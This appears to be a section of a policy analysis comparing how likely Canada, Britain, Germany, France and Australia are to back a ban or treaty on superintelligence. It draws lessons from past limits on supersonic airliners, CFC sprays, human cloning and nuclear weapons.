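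The total of 33 overstates how many legislators signed individually. The list names eight individual MPs, four senators, and Martin Champoux, who signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that favors independence for Quebec. If the total includes every Bloc member, about 21 of the 33 joined through his signature. The eight individual MPs are three Liberals, four Conservatives and an independent. Two of the Liberals, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, are former ministers, so the idea has some support inside the governing party. The 33 make up about one in 14 members of the two houses.

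ControlAI says its staff briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. If the Bloc counts as one signatory, 13 signatures from 120 briefings would be about one in nine, compared with nearly half of the uncommitted politicians ControlAI met in Britain. The comparison is rough because some signatories may not have been briefed and others may have signed since. Still, it fits the idea that politicians are much more willing to support regulation than prohibition.

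Canadian parliamentary committees have heard calls to ban the development of superintelligence. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, told the ethics committee in December 2025 that Canada should recognize superintelligence as a security threat, start negotiating a prohibition and prevent its development on Canadian soil. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, called the testimony "very disturbing" and wanted global rules. A witness made a similar case to a Senate committee in April 2026 (The Wire Report, *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion*, 2026).

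The committees also heard reasons to go slowly. In March the law professor Michael Geist appeared alongside Bengio at the industry committee. Geist (2026), in *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, calls the pressure to act quickly understandable but risky. He thinks Canada could become less competitive if it revived its previous AI bill, C-27, which largely copied the European approach and never passed. He would start with a modern privacy law and an AI transparency act. The Senate's human rights committee has more immediate concerns. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* describes the committee's study, which found that AI was already changing workplaces and might reduce entry-level jobs for young people.

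Canada's government has chosen evaluation and research instead of a limit. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a global "technology stability board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon said the new board would evaluate models before release. In September he met G7 and G20 ministers about AI safety and announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for Bengio's LawZero. But when a journalist asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and that funding.

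By December 3, Solomon was calling the board "more urgent" but would not confirm that it would be created (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*). Days earlier, the government had disclosed an apparent attack on its online export-control system that affected about 125,000 documents. Solomon spoke of attackers using AI to find weaknesses and announced $2 million for cyber defense research. Like Australia's response to the Medicare breach, this response addresses attacks but does not limit the training of more capable models.

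Canada's main AI legislation doesn't limit development either. Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* describes Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to intervene when users talk about suicide or violence. The bill would also create a digital safety regulator, which officials expect to take 18 months to set up after the bill passes. Neither C-34 nor a companion privacy bill had become law by late November, according to HeadTopics' *MPs Told AI Worsens Domestic Abuse, Deepfakes and Medical Gender Bias*.

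Supporters of a limit could introduce a private member's bill, but a draw decides which of these bills the Canadian House of Commons debates. One of them, the *Regulating the Online Use of Deepfakes Act*, was still waiting for its turn in May 2026, according to openparliament.ca. A member who wins a place in the draw normally gets a vote on the bill, which a British backbencher can't count on.

The Bloc could act more quickly by proposing a motion that calls for a treaty on one of the days when opposition parties choose the subject of debate in the Canadian House of Commons. These motions usually come to a vote. The motion would not bind the government, but it would press MPs to take a side. It would also show whether the party regards superintelligence as a priority or only endorsed a campaign.

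### Australia and Germany

The Medicare breach gives Australia the most vivid recent reason to act, but it is a better argument for an incident-reporting law than for a limit on development. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain. A limit on training in Australia would not have prevented it, because OpenAI built the agent elsewhere. Australia could do more about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach, by requiring companies that sell AI in the country to report such incidents within days.

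Public opinion in Germany looks favorable, judging by Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. The government signed the UN statement and is helping to fund LawZero. But ControlAI's campaign there was at an early stage in April 2026. Its German page named one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and still called on Canada to negotiate the treaty, evidently in text left over from another version.

German legislators also have less freedom to act alone than Canadian or Australian ones. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act authorizes it. Germany could try to justify a general cap as a matter of national security, which the Act leaves to member states, but companies could challenge the cap in court. France, Ireland and Finland face the same obstacle.

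A European limit would therefore more naturally come from the EU itself, which already has a compute threshold and officials who apply it. Turning the duties above that threshold into a prohibition would require the European Commission to propose the change and the European Parliament and most national governments to agree. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has offered to work with Canada and others on evaluating models, early warnings and AI security. Those aims are modest, and the EU has recently been postponing parts of the AI Act.

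### Comparing five countries

The table leaves out countries such as South Africa and Turkey. Their governments signed the UN statement, but their legislators' views on a ban are harder to establish. The experiment in the fourth column is by Lundgren and Tallberg.

| Country | Domestic developers | Dependence on US technology | Public opinion | Member's bill | Legislators committed to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
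| Britain | Google DeepMind, American-owned | High, including its main developer's parent | Strong preference for safety in the experiment; 60% for a ban in a campaign group's poll | Rarely passes without government help | More than 70 back a bill |
| Canada | Cohere, behind the frontier | High, including some publicly funded computing | Not in the experiment | Must win a draw, then usually gets a vote | 33 back a treaty, most through one signature |
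| Germany | None at the frontier | High for frontier models | Strong preference for safety and for international rules | Needs a party group or 5% of members to introduce it | One named supporter in April 2026 |
| France | Mistral, behind the frontier | Lower for models, high for chips | Not in the experiment | Scarce debating time | Unclear |
| Australia | None | High for models and chips | Not in the experiment | Rarely passes without government help | Unclear |

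Canada looks most likely to be the first of these countries to formally endorse a treaty against superintelligence. An entire party is on record in support, as are some Liberals and Conservatives, and the prime minister already wants an international body for AI. A high cap would not affect Cohere for years. Britain has a bill and more committed legislators, but it also has a frontier developer and a government that has rejected a ban. A domestic limit might burden Australia least, but its government has said nothing to suggest that it wants one.

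None of the five countries looks close to enacting a limit, which is a much bigger step than endorsing a treaty. Even the evidence for the ranking is weak. The last column largely reflects where ControlAI has worked. One employee, Samuel Buteau, briefed 34 Canadian lawmakers in February 2026 alone, and a similar effort in Canberra or Paris might produce a similar list. Most of the ministers' statements date from a few weeks of alarm in September. The opinion data don't distinguish Canada from Australia or France, and the experiment didn't ask about a ban in any of the five countries.

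Party leaders could also change the ranking quickly. In Canada, Britain and Australia, a government with a majority in the lower house can find time for almost any bill. If Carney or Albanese decided to back a limit, the number of backbenchers who had signed a statement would hardly matter.

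## Earlier limits on technologies and who adopted them first

People who hope for an early limit on AI often assume that legislatures will stop a technology before it matters economically, and that countries without the industry will act first. The five earlier cases below are evidence on both assumptions.

| Limit | Who acted first | Industry at stake at home | What producers did |
|---|---|---|---|
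| End of US funding for a supersonic airliner, 1971 | United States | Thousands of jobs | European and Soviet rivals continued but built few aircraft |
| Bans on CFC spray cans, 1975–79 | Oregon, Sweden and the United States | Five US producers, none in Sweden | European producers resisted into the late 1980s |
| Bans on cloning babies, from 1988 | Spain, Germany and Britain | Medical research only | There were no producers |
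| New Zealand's nuclear-free law, 1987 | New Zealand | None | The United States cut military ties |
| Nuclear weapons ban treaty, 2017 | Countries without nuclear weapons | None | All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out |

### The American supersonic airliner

In the 1960s the US government began funding the development of a supersonic transport (SST), a 300-seat airliner to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. Costs rose, and environmental groups objected to the noise and to possible damage to the climate and the ozone layer. The Senate cut the funds in December 1970, but a compromise kept the project going until March 1971.

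NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported the House's decision that month, and *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*, in Voteview's database of congressional votes, records the Senate's. Congress then voted three more times.

| Date in 1971 | Chamber | Decision | Vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| March 18 | House | Refused further funds | 215–204 | NZPA-Reuter |
| March 24 | Senate | Refused to restore funds | 51–46 | Voteview |
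| May 12 | House | Agreed to continue funding | 201–195 | Voteview |
| May 19 | Senate | Struck out $85.3 million for the project | 58–37 | Voteview |
| July 29 | House | Accepted the Senate's terms on funds for closing the program | 307–99 | Voteview |

The Senate voted in March against restoring money for the supersonic transport (SST), despite pressure from the administration, labor unions and industry, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. Time's *How the SST Died* recounts that President Nixon telephoned a wavering Republican, John Sherman Cooper, to plead for support. If three senators had changed sides, the Senate would have voted 49 to 48 to restore the money, though the House would still have had to agree. When the House reversed itself in May, Nixon welcomed the vote on behalf of thousands of workers on the program and spoke of keeping America's technological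 lead.

The case shows that a legislature can give up a prestigious technology even when rivals abroad continue and jobs are at stake. But Congress only stopped funding the airliner and did not ban companies from building one. No company went ahead without the subsidy.

The American decision did not stop the rival projects. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, note that Concorde and the Soviet aircraft went into production, though only in small numbers. They link the end of the American plans to a 1975 federal study of stratospheric flight. That study came too late to explain the 1971 votes, though earlier warnings about ozone may have influenced them. Supersonic airliners turned out to be a poor business, so the United States lost little by leaving them to others.

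### CFCs in spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The industry attacked their findings, including in full-page newspaper advertisements.

Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, but early efforts to get a federal ban failed. In July, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected environmental campaigners' request for one for lack of evidence, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

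Sweden, which usually gets the credit for the first national ban on CFCs in aerosols, announced its ban before the United States did but enforced it later. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) dates the Swedish ban to January 1978, two months before the American one. But Sweden's ban did not begin to take effect until June 30, 1979, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). By then American producers had stopped making CFCs for most sprays. Sweden had no CFC producers and the United States had five, so the case only partly supports the claim that countries without the industry lead.

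The American ban also cost little. CFC emissions from American sprays had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before any federal rule applied. The CPSC estimated that the phaseout would affect only a third to a half of the spray cans sold in the United States, because most of the others used different propellants. Andersen and colleagues report that consumer boycotts and local bans gained force once S.C. Johnson and other companies began advertising CFC-free products. The substitutes cost so much less that Mexico's spray industry also switched, with government support.

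After the United States banned CFC sprays, European manufacturers sold CFC-free ones there to keep their American customers, while denying at home that alternatives existed. The ban did not change what they sold in Europe. A small country's ban would have given them much less reason to adapt.

The early bans also left other uses of CFCs alone. In a paper on the Commission of the European Communities' *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), European officials gave sales figures for two major CFCs, in thousands of tonnes:

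| Use | 1976 | 1983 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sprays | 432 | 212 | −51% |
| Other uses | 318 | 433 | +36% |
| Total | 750 | 645 | −14% |

The officials argued that banning sprays would only delay the danger, because growth in refrigeration, foam and solvents would soon cancel out the reduction. They wanted to cap production capacity instead. But European factories were using only about 65 percent of their capacity, so output could have risen by about 55 percent before the cap had any effect. At growth of 3 percent a year, that rise would have taken about 15 years (ln(1.55) / ln(1.03), the formula used earlier for AI caps).

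The United States, Canada, Sweden and their allies proposed cutting CFCs in sprays, which they had largely done already. The European Community's proposal also matched its existing rules. Each side wanted the other to make the sacrifice. A country without frontier developers that proposes a worldwide cap on AI training may be suspected of wanting the same.

In May 1985, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica every spring since at least 1981. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). In March 1989, the European Community agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *W. Europeans to Ban Gases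 Destroying Ozone Layer*.

The order of events suggests that scientific evidence did more than the early bans to move the European governments. Better substitutes also helped. The Rapid Transition Alliance, which studies fast social change, says that American business opposed a general ban until 1986, when the largest producer, DuPont, had developed alternatives. In 1987 an international team of experts estimated that these alternatives would cost three to five times as much as CFCs to produce, so the protocol also included trade barriers against countries that stayed out. Andersen and colleagues credit these barriers with much of the protocol's early effect. Governments have since phased out 99 percent of the controlled substances.

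### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal. Many governments responded by banning reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed 30 countries and found national legislation in 23. Some countries had banned human cloning before Dolly, including Spain in 1988, Germany in 1990 and, implicitly, Sweden in 1991. None of the 30 countries surveyed had legislation or guidelines that permitted reproductive cloning.

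These laws count against the claim that countries without the industry go first, because Britain and Germany had strong biomedical research. They fit the claim about acting before a technology matters economically, because nobody was selling human reproductive cloning. Britain also acted very quickly. On November 15, 2001, the High Court ruled that an existing law did not cover embryos made by Dolly's method. The government introduced a new bill, which went through the House of Lords in one day. Opponents in the Commons tried to block it and lost by 288 votes to 49, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. According to the Department of Health, the ban became law on December 4, 19 days after the ruling.

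The British ban forbade placing a cloned embryo in a woman but let licensed scientists clone embryos for medical research. The US Congress failed to pass a federal ban because its members could not agree whether to allow that research.

In February 1998 Republican senators proposed banning human cloning for both reproduction and research. The bill seemed certain to pass until patient groups and biotechnology companies lobbied against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Fuel for Cloning Issue*. The motion to advance it got 42 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats had a narrower bill that would ban only reproductive cloning. The biotechnology industry officially supported that bill but made no effort to pass it after the broader one failed, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of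 the narrower bill, told colleagues there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow" because nobody could clone a human yet.

The US House passed a total ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and by 241 to 155 in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Cloning Receives a Makeover* describes how supporters of cloning research lobbied in 2002. They replaced the word "cloning" with terms such as "nuclear transplantation", recruited celebrities and 40 Nobel laureates, and placed more than 30 opinion articles in newspapers. By June the total ban had 42 supporters in the Senate, while nearly 60 senators wanted to ban reproductive cloning but protect research.

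Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, but no federal ban passed. Patients and companies valued other uses of the technique, and some opponents of cloning would not accept a law that allowed those uses. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way if it also restricted AI research that doctors or businesses wanted. They would have reason to fight the ban, and its supporters might refuse to narrow it.

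The same dispute defeated a binding ban on reproductive cloning, which France and Germany asked the United Nations to consider in 2001. Some governments feared that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would implicitly approve research cloning, while others would not give up the research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for an ambiguous, non-binding declaration, with 84 states in favor, 34 against and 37 abstaining. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, considered a treaty from 2008 to 2011 but could not agree on one. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, reports that Germany itself called a treaty premature in 2010.

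National bans on human cloning spread without a worldwide treaty. They show that governments shared a norm, but the norm was hardly tested. Most scientists thought human cloning would endanger both mother and child, so few would have attempted it even where it was legal.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

A UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on July 7, 2017, with 122 states in favor, the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty bans its members from developing, testing, making or possessing nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021. By December 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it.

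The nuclear weapons ban treaty fits the claim that countries without an industry are the first to limit it, but no nuclear-armed state has followed them. All nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on December 4, 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the total to grow (UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026)).

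Many countries without nuclear weapons have also stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Of these, 29 are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. None of the five countries compared earlier as possible leaders on AI has joined the treaty. Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons, and Canada, Germany and Australia depend on American ones. Reliance on American AI could discourage the same governments from acting to limit AI development.

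Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the treaty's review conference had influenced recent decisions by Britain to open an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans and by France to expand compensation for people harmed by its tests. Neither decision reduced the number of weapons, and the only evidence for the conference's influence is Parke's account.

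Supporters hope that the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that the treaty has recently gained members at about the same pace as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention did at a similar age. But the comparison doesn't mean much, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the original members of both older treaties, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined this one.

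### New Zealand's nuclear-free law

In July 1984 the New Zealand Labour Party won an election on a promise to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. Its government, led by David Lange, barred ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The US Navy would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. On February 4, 1985, Lange's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan, which was probably not nuclear-armed.

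Within days the United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. It also ended its guarantee to defend the country. Henry Cronic's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* uses declassified documents to show that the United States avoided economic punishment. New Zealand mattered little to American strategy, but officials worried that more important allies, especially Australia, would copy its anti-nuclear policy. They therefore made the consequences serious enough to discourage others.

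New Zealand did not give in. Parliament put the nuclear-free policy into law in 1987, and Lange called the loss of the alliance a "price we are prepared to pay". Polls cited by the International Churchill Society had found that three-quarters of New Zealanders wanted both nuclear-free status and full membership of the alliance. In a 1989 poll that required a choice, 52 percent preferred breaking defense ties to admitting nuclear-armed ships (NZHistory's *New Zealand goes nuclear-free*). By 1990 the main opposition party had accepted the policy. Many Americans likewise want both AI safety rules and a lead over other countries, though most voters preferred careful development when Fox News asked them to choose.

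The law also forbids New Zealanders to make or possess nuclear weapons, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear-free New Zealand turns 30* (2017). This ban did the United States no harm. The dispute between the two countries was over access to ports, which directly affected the US Navy. This fits the earlier expectation that Washington would object less to a small country's domestic cap on AI training than to a treaty campaign.

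New Zealand kept nuclear-armed ships out of its harbors but did not change American nuclear policy. The United States later removed nuclear weapons from most of its ships, in the early 1990s. The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Cuts-Off Military Ties With New Zealand* mentions global opposition to the weapons as part of the background, but the collapse of the Soviet Union is a much simpler explanation. An American warship visited New Zealand again in 2016, while the law banning nuclear-armed ships was still in force.

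### Failed attempts and missing records

These cases make limits look easier to adopt than they are, because historians mostly write about limits that someone adopted. Even the survey of cloning laws may have this bias. Pattinson and Caulfield included the 30 countries for which they could get reliable information, and a country with a law on cloning is easier to document than one without.

The failed attempts in these cases partly correct the impression that limits are easy to adopt. The House voted to ban human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill. Attempts to limit nuclear weapons also failed long before the 2017 treaty banning them. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

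There is also a bias in the other direction, because a government that quietly drops a technology may leave few records, and later observers may assume the technology never worked. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up on weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, although negotiations on a treaty against them failed. Nobody has a complete list of attempted limits, so these cases can't show how often limits succeed. They are more useful for showing what helped or blocked a particular limit.

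### How AI differs

Frontier AI differs from these earlier technologies most in its expected profit. Companies could replace CFCs in sprays with cheaper propellants, and the American supersonic airliner needed public money. Frontier developers raise hundreds of billions of dollars from private investors, so Congress can't stop them just by refusing to fund them. A limit on AI would have to forbid something companies badly want to do, and so far they have found no substitute for more capable general models. Narrow AI can do some of the same work, but investors are paying for systems that can do nearly all of it.

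AI also has military value. Armed forces eventually helped to phase out CFCs because they saw ozone loss as a security risk and could switch to other chemicals without becoming weaker. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and no state that has them has joined the treaty banning them. Generals might support a limit on AI if they feared losing control of their own systems more than they feared a rival's systems, but they would still be giving up a possible advantage.

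The danger from frontier AI is harder to measure than ozone loss, and researchers have no instrument that can measure how close a model is to escaping human control. Governments banned CFC sprays years before anyone reported the damage over Antarctica, which shows that they can act on a scientific prediction. But that ban required little sacrifice, and governments made much larger cuts in CFC use only after the damage was visible.

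Limits on frontier AI might be easier to enforce than limits on CFCs in one respect. The European officials who opposed the ban on CFC sprays wanted to limit production instead, because inspectors could monitor a few producers more easily than thousands of users. An industry association counted 20 CFC producers in Western Europe, Japan, Australia and most of the Americas. There are fewer frontier AI developers than that, and most are in two countries.
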